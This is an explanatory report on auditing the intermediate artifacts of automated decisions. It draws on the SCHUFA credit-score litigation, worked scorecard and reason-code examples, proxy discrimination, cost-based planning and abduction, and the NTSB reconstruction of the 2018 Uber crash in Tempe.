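# Auditing the intermediate steps of AI decisions

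## What intermediate artifacts are and who asks for them

An auditor of AI decisions can look for patterns in the outputs alone, for example by comparing refusals with approvals or accidents with miles driven, or can also examine the steps that led to them. An intermediate artifact is anything recordable that a decision system computes or writes between its input and its output. Examples include the credit score that a lender's software reads before it decides on a loan application, the routes that a navigation program worked out but did not choose, and the paragraphs that a language model (a program trained to continue text) writes before it gives its answer. What people can learn from these artifacts depends a good deal on who is asking and why.

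In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a German case in which a lender refused a loan to a woman, referred to as OQ, after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it would not disclose the elements that went into the score or their weighting, which it called a trade secret. It added that its business partners make the actual decisions.

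OQ wanted to know why. In October 2018 she complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who instead had to decide whether SCHUFA had followed the rules for scoring. German law at the time required, among other things, that the data behind a score be demonstrably relevant to the prediction and not consist of addresses alone. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, finding that nothing established a breach. Supervisors tend to ask, as the commissioner did, whether a system applied a stated policy, which may come from a statute or from the firm itself. The lender's own auditor plays no part in the judgment, but would have asked instead whether the file was complete and whether the lender could still show, two years later, which score it received, on which day, and what cut-off it used.

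No single document covers all of this. OQ needed the elements and their weights, and probably some account of what would have changed the result. Nothing in her own file shows whether the data was relevant, because that depends on statistics from when SCHUFA built the score. The lender could not have helped her either, because it did not have the information, as the German court that referred the case pointed out.

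### Three kinds of artifact

Artifacts differ in whether the output depends on them. A simple test is to change the artifact, keep everything else the same, and rerun the rest of the calculation. This gives a counterfactual, a statement of what the output would have been if a given input or step had been different.

In an invented example, a lender's scorecard gives an applicant 180 points for time at the current address, 210 for payment history and 190 for existing debts. The lender approves anyone with 600 or more. The total is 580, so the system refuses the application, and a template adds a sentence about the applicant's short time at the address to the letter.

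The table of points, the cut-off of 600 and any additional rules, such as automatic refusal after an insolvency, are fixed parameters. They stretch the definition a little, since a person or a training procedure set them before this applicant applied. They still fit it because every calculation uses them and the output depends on them by construction. With a cut-off of 575, for example, the applicant would get the loan. A particular parameter can still have no effect in a particular case, as with the insolvency rule here.

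The numbers 180, 210, 190 and 580 are values computed for one case. In a hiring system, the equivalent might be a ranked list of candidates; in a route planner, it might be the score of each route, including the rejected ones. The output depends on such a value if a later step uses it. Even a rejected route's score counts, because the planner compares the routes and would have chosen the second-best one if its score had been good enough. But systems also log numbers that no later step uses, such as a confidence value that is only sent to a dashboard, and these look the same in the log as the rest.

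OQ's score was an intermediate value for the lender but the finished product for SCHUFA. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholarship, points to the passage in the judgment where an insufficient score leads "in almost all cases" to refusal. The court treated the score itself as the decision on that factual basis. Whether a value is intermediate or an output therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, and firms have an interest in where that is. SCHUFA was, among other things, proposing a boundary when it said that its partners make the decisions.

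Another kind of artifact is text about the case. If someone deletes the sentence about the address from the refusal letter, or replaces it with one about debts, the applicant is still refused. A rationale that a system writes after the decision cannot have influenced it. A chain of thought, the text that a language model writes before its answer, can influence the answer, because the model computes the answer from all the preceding text, including its own. Experiments are needed to tell whether it does in a given case, and this report covers them later, with language models. Most readers will look at text first because it is the only artifact in ordinary language, but its link to the output is the least certain.

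### Two senses of "weight"

Part of what SCHUFA withheld from OQ was a set of weights, and the word has two common meanings. In a scorecard, a weight belongs to a criterion with a name. The general form is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is a fact about the applicant, coded as a number, and each w sets how much that fact counts. SCHUFA has moved towards publishing this sort of thing. Its new score, in use since March 2026, runs from 100 to 999 points, and SCHUFA describes it as the sum of points for twelve criteria, with the points reflecting the weightings. The method before that used 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*

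A neural network also has weights that set how much each term counts, but its terms are harder to interpret. A small network with one intermediate layer computes h = f(Wx) and then an output from Vh, where W and V are tables of weights and f is a non-linear function. Each entry of h is a mixture of all the inputs, so a weight in V multiplies something that has no name, and nobody can point to the weight that stands for payment history. Large language models repeat this step through many layers and have billions of weights.

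A regulator who demands "the weights" will get a page from one firm and an enormous file from another, and both firms will have complied in full. With the enormous file and the code that goes with it, the regulator can run the model and test it, but can't read the reasons for its decisions from the file.

### Traceability and auditability

Traceability is the ability to follow an output back through the recorded steps, data and versions that produced it. Definitions vary in how much they require. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, quotes the international standard on software life cycles, ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which defines traceability only as the "degree to which a relationship can be established" between items such as requirements and system elements. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) uses a much stricter definition that includes how a system came to exist and for what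 purpose.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) illustrates what traceability requires with a hypothetical bank whose chat assistant recommends a mortgage to a customer. The bank's underwriters later tell the customer that the product is unsuitable. To review the incident, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running in that channel at that moment, which prompt templates and settings were active, who had approved the deployment, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. According to the paper, this information is spread over experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads in many organisations. Azarang reports a real failure of a similar sort. A software pipeline had approved the release of an AI system based on fourteen evidence records, but the field that should have identified the system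 was empty in all fourteen, so none of them could be tied to the system released.

*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) defines auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant artifacts for answering "concrete audit questions". Its example questions include who created a model and what measures its developers took against bias. For a system that extracts information from environmental permits for a federal agency, one question was whether a given run had completed successfully. Under this definition, a system can be auditable for some questions and not for others, and one can check each question in turn. The artifacts include design documents as well as logs of the running system, but design documents are not intermediate artifacts in the sense used here, because they lie outside the system's computations.

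*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability more broadly, as the capacity of a system to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against predefined standards. This definition rightly requires independence, but it is harder to apply because it gives no way to tell when the capacity is sufficient. The question-by-question version seems the better working definition.

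A decision can be traceable without being auditable. SCHUFA could presumably trace OQ's score back to the data and the weights, but an auditor at the lender trying to learn how the score was calculated would have found only a number in the file, and nobody would have been obliged to tell them more.

### Who the auditors and regulators are

Researchers sort auditors into first, second and third parties, which are roughly the organisation itself, someone tied to it by contract, and an outsider. In the permit system, the first-party auditors were the system's operators, who had no expertise in machine learning, and the agency's legal analysts. Internal auditors see more of a system than other auditors do, but their findings convince the fewest people. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent, partly because organisations seldom publish the results.

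External auditors include audit firms, researchers, civil society groups and, in the European Union, notified bodies, which are independent organisations that member states designate to check whether certain high-risk AI systems meet the law's requirements. Several regulators are usually involved as well. For a German credit score, these include the data protection authority to which OQ complained and the banking supervisor. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score?*, a bank can generally adopt the new score only after notifying the supervisor and obtaining approval. Courts become involved when someone appeals.

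### Reviewability, a rival notion

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, think it is a mistake to concentrate on models. They propose reviewability instead, which calls for records of the whole process by which an organisation makes automated decisions, from the choice to buy or build a system, through training and testing, to its use and any later investigation. The idea comes from English administrative law. A court reviewing a public body's decision mostly asks whether the process was proper, for example whether the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, rather than whether the outcome was right. The body has no general duty to give reasons.

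That last requirement can be applied to software surprisingly well. To check it, a reviewer looks at the factors the designers selected, the data they trained the model on, the inputs for this applicant, and the model's intermediate inferences. The reviewer does not need to understand how the model turns the inputs into those inferences. This looks promising for OQ's case, since the rule that data must be relevant to the prediction is about what the designers chose.

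Cobbe and colleagues also argue against keeping and disclosing everything. Too much information, or information in the wrong form, obscures how a decision was made, whether the organisation intends this or fails to consider its readers. They want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever is owed the account, and a court, a regulator and an applicant will each be owed a different one.

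A sound process can still produce a wrong decision in a single case, for example if the live system is using last year's table of points. Reviewability covers logs from the running system as well as paperwork, so a reviewer can check for such errors, but the check relies on intermediate artifacts being accurate. The two notions overlap enough that Verma and colleagues merge them. The remaining disagreement is mostly about where to look first, and for many legal questions Cobbe and colleagues are probably right that the answer lies with the people who commissioned and designed the system.

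### Transparency and explainability

Verma and colleagues use "transparency" to mean that information about a system's design, data, decision process and context of use is available. Explainability also requires that people can understand that information.

A system can be auditable without being transparent to the public. Agence Europe's *A clear explanation must accompany any decision resulting from an automated credit assessment* summarises a later CJEU ruling on automated credit assessment. The court ruled that a firm claiming business secrecy must give the protected information to the competent authorities, who then decide how much the applicant may see. It also held that neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is enough to explain a decision. The applicant must be able to tell how different data would have affected the result.

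Some of SCHUFA's critics say they now have transparency without explainability. The company calls its new score completely transparent, and it does disclose the criteria and the points. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), collects complaints that advice centres received between March and May 2026. People write that their rating fell when the system changed, although their finances had not, and that SCHUFA answered specific questions with general replies. One man with more than 300,000 euros available and no debts objects to his score of 695.

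Advisers picked out these striking cases, and vzbv warns that they do not show how common such problems are. Some people cannot find out what changed their score. Others, like the customer who loses points for switching providers, know the reason but do not accept that it should count. Explaining more about how the score is calculated would help only the first group. The second group wants a justification for the criteria, which requires looking at how SCHUFA chose them.

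An explanation can be easy to understand but wrong about the system. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to its reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then explains a model's decisions. Its explanations may be convincing, but nothing guarantees that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, will mistake the explanation for the model's reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise notes that language models' fluent explanations can miss the intermediate computations that influenced the output.

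## Weights and scores in models that add up points

An additive scorecard, like the one in the earlier example of the refused applicant, leaves very little room for an explanation to depart from the computation. Its whole rule fits on one line:

S = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, and the lender approves if S ≥ c

Each p is the number of points for one characteristic (a product wx in the general formula), and c is the cutoff. Anyone with the table of points and the applicant's file can redo the sum by hand. The characteristics do not interact, so ten more points for payment history raise the total by ten whatever else is in the file. If disclosing every step could settle why a lender refused someone, it would do so for a model this simple.

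### How lenders derive the points

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, describe the conventional method, which starts from past loans. For each category of each characteristic, the lender calculates a weight of evidence (WoE), which measures how common the category is among people who defaulted compared with people who repaid:

WoE = ln(share of defaulters in the category / share of non-defaulters in the category)

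Suppose 1,000 of a lender's 10,000 past loans ended in default. Of the 1,000 defaulters, 300 (30%) had missed a payment in the year before they applied, compared with 900 (10%) of the 9,000 borrowers who repaid. The weight of evidence (WoE) of a missed payment is ln(0.30/0.10), or about 1.10. The WoE of a year without missed payments is ln(0.70/0.90), or about −0.25.

Each of these numbers reflects only one characteristic, so the lender fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that here finds the coefficient for each characteristic that makes them jointly predict default as well as possible. A category's contribution to the score is its WoE times the coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.8, a missed payment contributes 0.88 and a clean year −0.20, in units of the log odds of default. The lender then flips the sign, so that more points mean less risk, and picks a scale. At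 50 points per unit, the missed payment subtracts 44 points and the clean year adds 10. Adding a constant keeps the numbers in the table positive.

The cutoff is a separate decision about how much risk to accept. Sudjianto and Burakov test their methods on simulated credit files and set the cutoff to decline the riskiest 20 percent of applicants.

Under this method, a category has the same value for everybody. A borrower who is using 85 percent of the available credit gets the same WoE for it whether they have a fifteen-year credit history with no late payments or a two-year history with several recent ones. This makes a scorecard easy to read, but it can make it wrong about individuals. Sudjianto and Burakov built a simulated population in which a short credit history is a bad sign for people who use little of their credit and a good sign for everyone else. Among applicants for whom the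 length of the history mattered noticeably, its WoE pointed in the right direction only 28 percent of the time. They designed the population to have this pattern, so the result shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how common it is among real borrowers.

### One refusal and three first reasons

A hypothetical lender scores applicants on payment history, credit utilisation (the share of available credit in use) and length of credit history. One applicant gets 120, 40 and 30 points, for a total of 190. The cutoff is 230, so the lender refuses the application.

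Lenders usually report refusals with reason codes, short standard phrases such as "length of credit history". To pick one, the lender must compare the applicant's points with a baseline to see where the applicant did badly. The table below shows how far the applicant falls short of three possible baselines: the average of applicants who just passed, the average of all applicants, and the highest points available.

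| Baseline | Payment history | Credit utilisation | Length of history | Sum of shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just-passing average | 140 − 120 = 20 | 50 − 40 = 10 | 45 − 30 = 15 | 45 |
| All-applicant average | 145 − 120 = 25 | 95 − 40 = 55 | 40 − 30 = 10 | 90 |
| Maximum | 200 − 120 = 80 | 100 − 40 = 60 | 120 − 30 = 90 | 230 |

The applicant's main problem is payment history if the comparison is with people who just passed, utilisation if it is with all applicants, and length of history if it is with the maximum. These lead to quite different advice, because an applicant can reduce utilisation by paying down a credit card but can do little about length of history except wait.

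None of the rankings contains an error. Because the model is additive, the shortfalls in each row add up exactly to the difference between the baseline's total and the applicant's, so the disagreement does not come from an imprecise method of explanation. The rows divide up different gaps, of 45, 90 and 230 points, and none of them equals the 40 points by which the applicant missed the cutoff.

Asking which single characteristic would have reversed the refusal still requires a baseline, because the answer depends on how far each characteristic is raised. If the baseline is the all-applicant average, only utilisation reverses the decision on its own. Raising payment history to that average gives a total of 215, raising length of history gives 200, and raising utilisation gives 245, which the lender approves. If each is raised to the just-passing average instead, the totals are 210, 200 and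 205, all refusals. Raising any one of the three to its maximum reverses the refusal. The nearest passing profile, measured by straight-line distance in points, adds 13⅓ points to each characteristic, so the three reasons tie.

The lender's record of this decision doesn't contain "the reason" for it, even if the points, total, cutoff and table are complete and accurate and the applicant accepts them all. The reason depends on a baseline that someone has to choose, and two of the baselines in the table come from other people's files.

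### Which baselines US lenders may use

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has to give the applicant the principal reasons, or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, note that neither the statutes nor the regulation defines a principal reason well. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the responsible agency, gives more detail in its official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, it describes two ways of selecting reasons from a scoring system:

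- find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants whose total was at or slightly above the minimum passing score;
- find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants.

Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either of the CFPB's two methods. The invented lender could therefore give payment history or utilisation as its first reason and follow the commentary either way. The CFPB does not mention the maximum as a baseline, so a lender that used it would have to argue that its results are similar enough. That would be difficult in this applicant's case, because length of history comes second under one of the CFPB's methods and last under the other.

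Measuring from the top is nevertheless common, according to *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. They consider a percentile such as the median more reasonable. They also discuss measuring from the closest point at which the model would have approved the applicant, which shows the smallest change that would have led to approval. But the approval boundary is an estimate, and every applicant gets a different baseline, which is hard to explain to customers. They do not choose one baseline, because "any reference point will work" for their method.

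With three characteristics, the lender could list all of them. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but it thinks more than four are unlikely to help. If a scorecard has twelve characteristics and each letter gives four reasons, the baseline determines which problems the applicant hears about. The letter also does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

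Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a baseline near the cutoff, because a refusal letter explains why the lender refused rather than approved, and is partly meant to show applicants where they fell short. On this view, the applicant should be compared with people who only just qualified, which puts payment history first in the example. Barocas and colleagues observe, however, that neither of the CFPB's methods uses the decision boundary. In the example, the just-passing average totals 235, only five points above the cutoff, but the method compares one factor at a time and does not check whether closing a gap would change the decision. If the applicant closed the top-ranked gap of 20 points, the lender would still refuse. Shanklin and colleagues probably have the better account of what the applicant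 did worse than successful applicants, but an applicant who wants to know what to do next also needs the counterfactual.

Even a baseline of "applicants who just passed" can be defined in more than one way. In their simulation, Sudjianto and Burakov compared each declined applicant with 50 random people from the just-passing group, and then with the 50 from that group whose files the model treated as most similar to the applicant's. Their model consists of decision trees and does not add up points, so they used a feature attribution method to divide the score gap among the characteristics. Changing the baseline changed the leading reason for 32 percent of applicants. The leading reason changed for only about 7 percent when they kept the baseline and replaced the fitted model with the true risk formula, which they had written themselves.

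In one case, chosen because the change was so large, the applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53 percent of the available credit. The random group also used 53 percent on average but had fewer late payments, so late payments were the main reason. Everyone in the similar group had paid late at some point, but they used only 27 percent of their credit on average, so revolving credit became the main reason. Both groups fit the CFPB's description.

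The CFPB adds that a lender may calculate the averages while developing the system or while using it. Two lenders with identical tables and the same method could give different reasons if only one has updated its averages. A lender that wants to reproduce its reasons years later has to keep the baseline, its date and the selection rule along with the points.

### What a readable table proves

The table does answer some questions, such as whether race directly affects the score. If race is not among the characteristics, it has no direct effect, because a plain sum has no other inputs.

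The table also shows that the same rule applied to every applicant. Two people in the same categories get the same points, and an auditor can confirm this by recalculating a sample of past decisions. Recalculation also catches arithmetic errors, and checking the assigned categories against the original files catches applicants whom the system put in the wrong category. All of this assumes that the auditor has the table that the live system used on the day of each decision.

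These findings are valuable, and they may be enough for a supervisor who wants to know whether a lender followed its own policy. But they only describe the rule, and many disputes are about how the rule affects different people.

### Proxies

A proxy is a permitted variable that stands in for a barred one because the two are correlated. Suppose a lender uses only payment history, worth 120 points if good and 90 if poor, and district, worth 60 points for North and 20 for South. The possible totals are 180, 150, 140 and 110, so with a cutoff of 130 the lender refuses only applicants from the South with a poor payment history.

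Suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants, A and B. The law bars the lender from considering which group someone belongs to, and the table does not include it. Half of each group's applicants in each district have a good payment history. Group A has 90 members in the North and 10 in the South, while group B has 10 in the North and 90 in the South. The lender refuses 5 people from group A (half of the 10 in the South) and 45 from group B (half of the 90 in the South).

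Group membership has a weight of zero, and the two groups have equally good payment histories. Yet members of group A get 56 points on average for their district, and members of group B get 24. If the lender scored group membership instead of district, giving 60 points to group A and 20 to group B, it would refuse nobody from group A and 50 people from group B. Leaving out group membership, the barred variable, removes only a fifth of the difference between the groups. The German rule in OQ's case, under which a score could not consist of addresses alone, would not prohibit this scorecard, because the scorecard also uses payment history.

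To discover any of this, an auditor needs data on where the members of each group live, which the table does not contain and the lender may not have. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6* indicates that Regulation B bars lenders from obtaining certain information about applicants, or from using it for anything except a self-test.

The refusal counts do not show why the lender included district, either. District may predict default well even among people with the same payment history, or the lender may have picked it because of who lives there, and the points would look the same in both cases. This distinction now matters more in US credit law. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency's April 2026 rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no liability for disparate impact, or unequal results from a neutral rule. Mondaq's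 *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* points out that adopting neutral criteria as proxies still counts as intentional discrimination, and that the change does not affect the Fair Housing Act or state laws. Under the credit act, then, a complainant in group B would mostly need evidence about the lender's reasons for using district, such as internal memos or tests of alternatives. Shanklin and colleagues note that the 2026 rule kept the requirement to give reasons.

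### Overlapping inputs and the choice of weights

Weights also become hard to read when two inputs carry the same information. Suppose a lender gives 60 points for having no missed payments, and then replaces this entry with two, one for each of two credit bureaus whose records always agree. Since x₁ = x₂,

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)x₁

and only the sum of the weights matters. The lender can use 60 and 0, or 30 and 30, or 100 and −40, and every applicant gets the same total. Data on past loans cannot show which split is right, because all of them fit equally well. A reader who sees 30 and 30 might think that missed payments count for half as much as they do. A reader who sees 100 and −40 might think that the lender penalises a clean record at the second bureau.

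The split can change the reasons without changing any decision. Suppose an applicant is 60 points below the baseline for a missed payment and 45 below it for utilisation. If the model has a single entry for missed payments, the missed payment is the first reason. If the 60 points are split equally between two entries, utilisation comes first.

Real characteristics overlap only in part, but the effect can still be large. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, utilisation below 20 percent had a WoE of −1.71 when considered alone, a strong sign of safety. Once the rest of the file was known, the same revolving-credit information added only −0.49 on average for people with established files and −0.12 for people with short ones, because late payments and recent credit applications had already supplied much of it. A scorecard's regression coefficients adjust for such overlap, but each coefficient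 is the same for everybody.

A lender can group related inputs and give one reason for the whole group. Sudjianto and Burakov group balance, credit limit and utilisation, because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit. Grouping prevents duplicate reasons, but someone has to choose the groups, and several small shortfalls in a broad group can add up to make it the top-ranked reason.

The finished table also omits how the lender built it, including which characteristics it tried and dropped, where it drew the boundaries between categories, and which loans it used. The loans are a particular problem because lenders usually observe repayment only for people they approved. In the simulation, an earlier approval policy accepted 69 percent of applicants, of whom 3.3 percent defaulted, compared with 8.7 percent of all applicants. If such a policy rejects most people with high utilisation,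 the few it accepts will tend to have unusually good files in other respects. High utilisation may then look safer in the loan data than it is among all applicants, and the new table will score it too favourably. To check for this, an auditor needs the old approval policy and the records of the development sample.

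## Costs and rejected alternatives in search and planning systems

A search or planning system has to choose among several options, and usually has to find them first, whereas a scorecard rates one applicant at a time. A self-driving car finds and chooses between manoeuvres many times a minute. With a record of the rejected options, an auditor can examine what else the system might have done and how close it came to doing it.

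Most of these systems generate candidates, discard those that break a constraint, give each remaining candidate a cost, and choose the one with the lowest cost. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes software that governs how AI agents carry out requests, and gives an example that follows much the same steps. A compliance officer asks for a regulatory report on a dataset. The candidates are the dataset's own summary function, a summarisation service in the United States, a cheaper cloud model, and a job on the organisation's own machines. The system discards the US service because the data must stay in Europe, and the cloud model because it breaks a rule on personal data. It then ranks the other two by cost, speed and trust level.

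A useful record holds something different at each step:

| Step | What to record |
|---|---|
| Generate candidates | Every candidate, the inputs available to the generator, and its version and settings |
| Apply constraints | For each discarded candidate, the rule it broke, the version of that rule, and the value that broke it |
| Calculate costs | For each remaining candidate, the estimate and the weight for every term, as well as the total |
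| Select | The winner, the runner-up, the gap between them, and the rule for ties |

The reason for a rejection determines what would have changed the result. A lower price would not have prevented the rejection of the US service, which never reached the costing step, but it might have helped a candidate that lost on cost. Some filters also stop at the first broken rule. If the log lists only the data's location as the reason, the US service may break other rules too, in which case moving its servers to Europe would not be enough.

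Recording why a system rejected each candidate can also expose faults in its rules. Chernov imagines a financial firm with one rule that keeps European personal data in the EU and another that allows only a highly trusted service to process sensitive financial data. The only such service runs in the United States, so no service is allowed to process data that falls under both rules. The conflict is easy to see if the log lists each candidate with the rule that eliminated it, but looks like a technical failure if the log contains just an error message.

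### A braking decision

Suppose a driving system has noticed a cyclist who may or may not pull out. It has three options and calculates

Cost = time + 2 × discomfort + 10 × risk

The estimates, in that order, are (2, 0, 0.4) for keeping speed, (4, 1, 0.1) for gentle braking, and (6, 3, 0) for hard braking.

| Option | Time | 2 × discomfort | 10 × risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
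| Gentle braking | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Hard braking | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |

The system keeps the car at the same speed, the cyclist pulls out, and the car hits them. An auditor wants to know what, if anything, was wrong with the decision.

The weight on risk, w, might have been too low. Keeping speed costs 2 + 0.4w and gentle braking costs 6 + 0.1w. The two are equal when 0.3w = 4, so gentle braking has the lowest cost when w is between about 13.3 and 60. Above 60, hard braking does. The weight expresses a value judgement about how much delay and jolting is acceptable to avoid a given amount of risk.

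Alternatively, the weight may have been reasonable and the estimate wrong. If r is the risk of keeping speed, that option has a cost of 2 + 10r, and gentle braking has the lower cost once r passes 0.5. If an auditor goes back to the sensor data and concludes that the risk was really 0.6, the fault was in the estimate, because the same formula would have made the car brake with the right number. Engineers can improve an estimate, but the weight is a decision for whoever is responsible for the company's attitude to risk, and perhaps for a regulator.

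An auditor needs more than the total cost of each option or the cost of each term. A risk term of 4 could be 10 × 0.4 or 20 × 0.2, and the decision would be the same. The record has to give the weight and the estimate separately, and the estimate needs a unit so that the auditor knows what to count when checking it. Suppose a risk of 0.4 means four collisions in 1,000 such situations. One collision doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, because a few are expected at that rate. But the auditor can collect thousands of decisions with estimates near 0.4 and count how many ended in a collision.

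Two small errors can together produce a bad decision that correcting only one of them would not change. With a weight of 12 and a risk of 0.45, keeping speed has a cost of 7.4 and gentle braking has a cost of 7.2, so the car brakes. If only the weight changes to 12, the costs are 6.8 for keeping speed and 7.2 for braking. If only the risk changes to 0.45, they are 6.5 and 7. The car keeps its speed in both cases.

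### Explanations as candidates

The candidates can also be explanations, as in abduction, which is inference to the best explanation. One version, weighted abduction, attaches costs to what an explanation assumes. Hobbs, Stickel and colleagues (1993) developed it at the research institute SRI for interpreting texts, in *Interpretation As Abduction*. Their system tries to prove a text from what is already known, makes assumptions where it has to, and looks for the minimal explanation of why the text would be true. *On the Generation of Alternative Explanations with Implications for Belief Revision* (2013) has a simpler example of ranking explanations by cost, in which nobody answers the phone in Tony's office and the lowest-cost explanation, at 8, is that Tony is out.

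*Modeling Variations of First-Order Horn Abduction in Answer Set Programming* (2015) describes how weighted abduction passes costs from observations to the assumptions that explain them. Each observation starts with a cost. When the system explains an observation by an assumption, the observation's cost moves to the assumption, multiplied by a weight attached to the rule linking the two. If the same assumption explains two observations, the system counts it once, at the lower cost. An explanation's total cost is the sum of the costs of everything it assumes.

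Suppose a bank's security software notices a login from abroad and an unusually large transfer, and each starts with a cost of 100. The software considers two explanations:

- A stolen password explains the login with a weight of 1.2 and the transfer with a weight of 0.9. Its cost is 120 by the first route and 90 by the second, so it counts as 90.
- A holiday explains the login with a weight of 0.6, and a house purchase explains the transfer with a weight of 0.7. Together they cost 60 + 70 = 130.

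The software chooses the stolen password as its explanation and blocks the account. A holiday explains the login at a lower cost, and a house purchase explains the transfer at a lower cost, but the innocent explanation needs both, and their combined cost is higher. If the record includes this rejected pair and its costs, a bank employee can see that the software considered a holiday. An employee who knows that the customer had booked a trip can also work out whether this would have changed the decision, because the software would choose the pair only if the holiday's cost were below 20.

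Weights like these are fixed in advance for a whole application. Motoura, Hoshino and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Logical Formalisation of a Hypothesis in Weighted Abduction* that they do not suit every case, so the system may not select the explanation that the user finds most plausible. They propose a dialogue in which the system presents several hypotheses, the user marks properties of them as right, wrong or neutral, and the system generates new hypotheses that fit. They prove that the dialogue ends under reasonable conditions. In the more elaborate of their two versions, it also reaches hypotheses with all the properties that the user's target hypotheses share. The dialogue makes use of rejected alternatives while the system is still running, when a user can correct the choice.

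Motoura and colleagues also describe the technique as a planning method. To get a high flow through a pipe in a plant, the software treats the high flow as if it had already been observed and looks for an explanation. The explanation it finds, that opening a faucet caused the flow, serves as the operating procedure.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place without a crosswalk. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had done from data that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group supplied.

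According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the automated driving system classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from the typical goal of that kind of object and from the object's earlier positions, or tracking history. For a vehicle in a lane, for instance, the goal was normally to continue along the lane. Objects in the "other" class had no goal, so the system treated them as static. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the tracking history and treated the object as new.

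The NTSB's timeline begins when the woman was about 350 feet away:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
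| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The system never predicted that the woman would cross. Until the last 1.5 seconds, it alternated between two wrong predictions. After each change of classification it predicted that she would stay where she was, and when a classification lasted long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane.

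At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the woman to the right. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do, while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. At 0.2 seconds a collision was still unavoidable within the system's braking limits. Uber had designed the system to respond to that situation with an alert and a gradual slowdown, not with the hardest permitted braking to soften the impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

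Without these records, investigators could easily have reached a different conclusion. The log shows that the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system reported no sensor failures. The video from the forward-facing cameras alone would suggest that she came out of the dark too late for anyone to react, because she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. The car was also slowing down before the system detected the emergency, because 3.6 seconds before impact it had planned to slow for a right turn at the next intersection. Without the record of that plan, the slowdown would look like a reaction to her.

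The records also make it possible to distinguish bad estimates from value judgements, as in the braking example. The predicted paths were bad estimates. The one-second suppression of braking was closer to a value judgement, since Uber had introduced it out of concern that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. Uber later changed both. The software now keeps an object's history when its classification changes and can assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing between intersections. It no longer suppresses braking in an emergency, and it brakes even if that can only make a crash less severe.

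To find out whether such changes would have mattered, Uber simulated the crash with a version of the software from September 2018. This version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. The result comes from Uber, and it compares two whole versions of the software, so it does not show which change was responsible. Running the old version with only the tracking history restored would be a better test of that fault.

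The classifications show predictions repeatedly returning to "static," but the NTSB also needed the design rule about tracking history to explain why. It needed other evidence to determine whether Uber should have expected someone to cross there. Uber's vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators reported encountering people who crossed between intersections, and operator training covered the situation.

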